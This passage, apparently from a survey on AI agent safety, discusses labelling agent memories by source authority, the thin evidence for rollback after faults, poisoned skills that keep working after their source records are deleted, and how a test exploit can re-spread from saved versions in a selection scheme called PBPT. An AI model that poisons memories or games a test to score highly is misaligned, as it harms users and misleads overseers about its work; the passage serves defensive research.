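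Chen and colleagues tested part of this idea by labelling each memory with what its source had the authority to approve. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs of cases, and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before. The experiment did not test whether a record makes it possible to find every descendant of a bad memory.

Rollback has much less evidence behind it. The survey compares twelve groups of evaluations, and none fully tests whether a system can restore its state after a fault, though two test it partly. Deleting the source is not enough, since in one study of poisoned skills 80% of the attacks still worked after the researchers deleted the original records.

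A rollback also requires repairing the test, or selection will reward the same exploit again. In PBPT, the exploit could also return from the pool of saved versions, because a version that cheated would have a high score and remain available to copy. The designer would therefore have to rescore every saved version on the repaired test before letting any member copy it.
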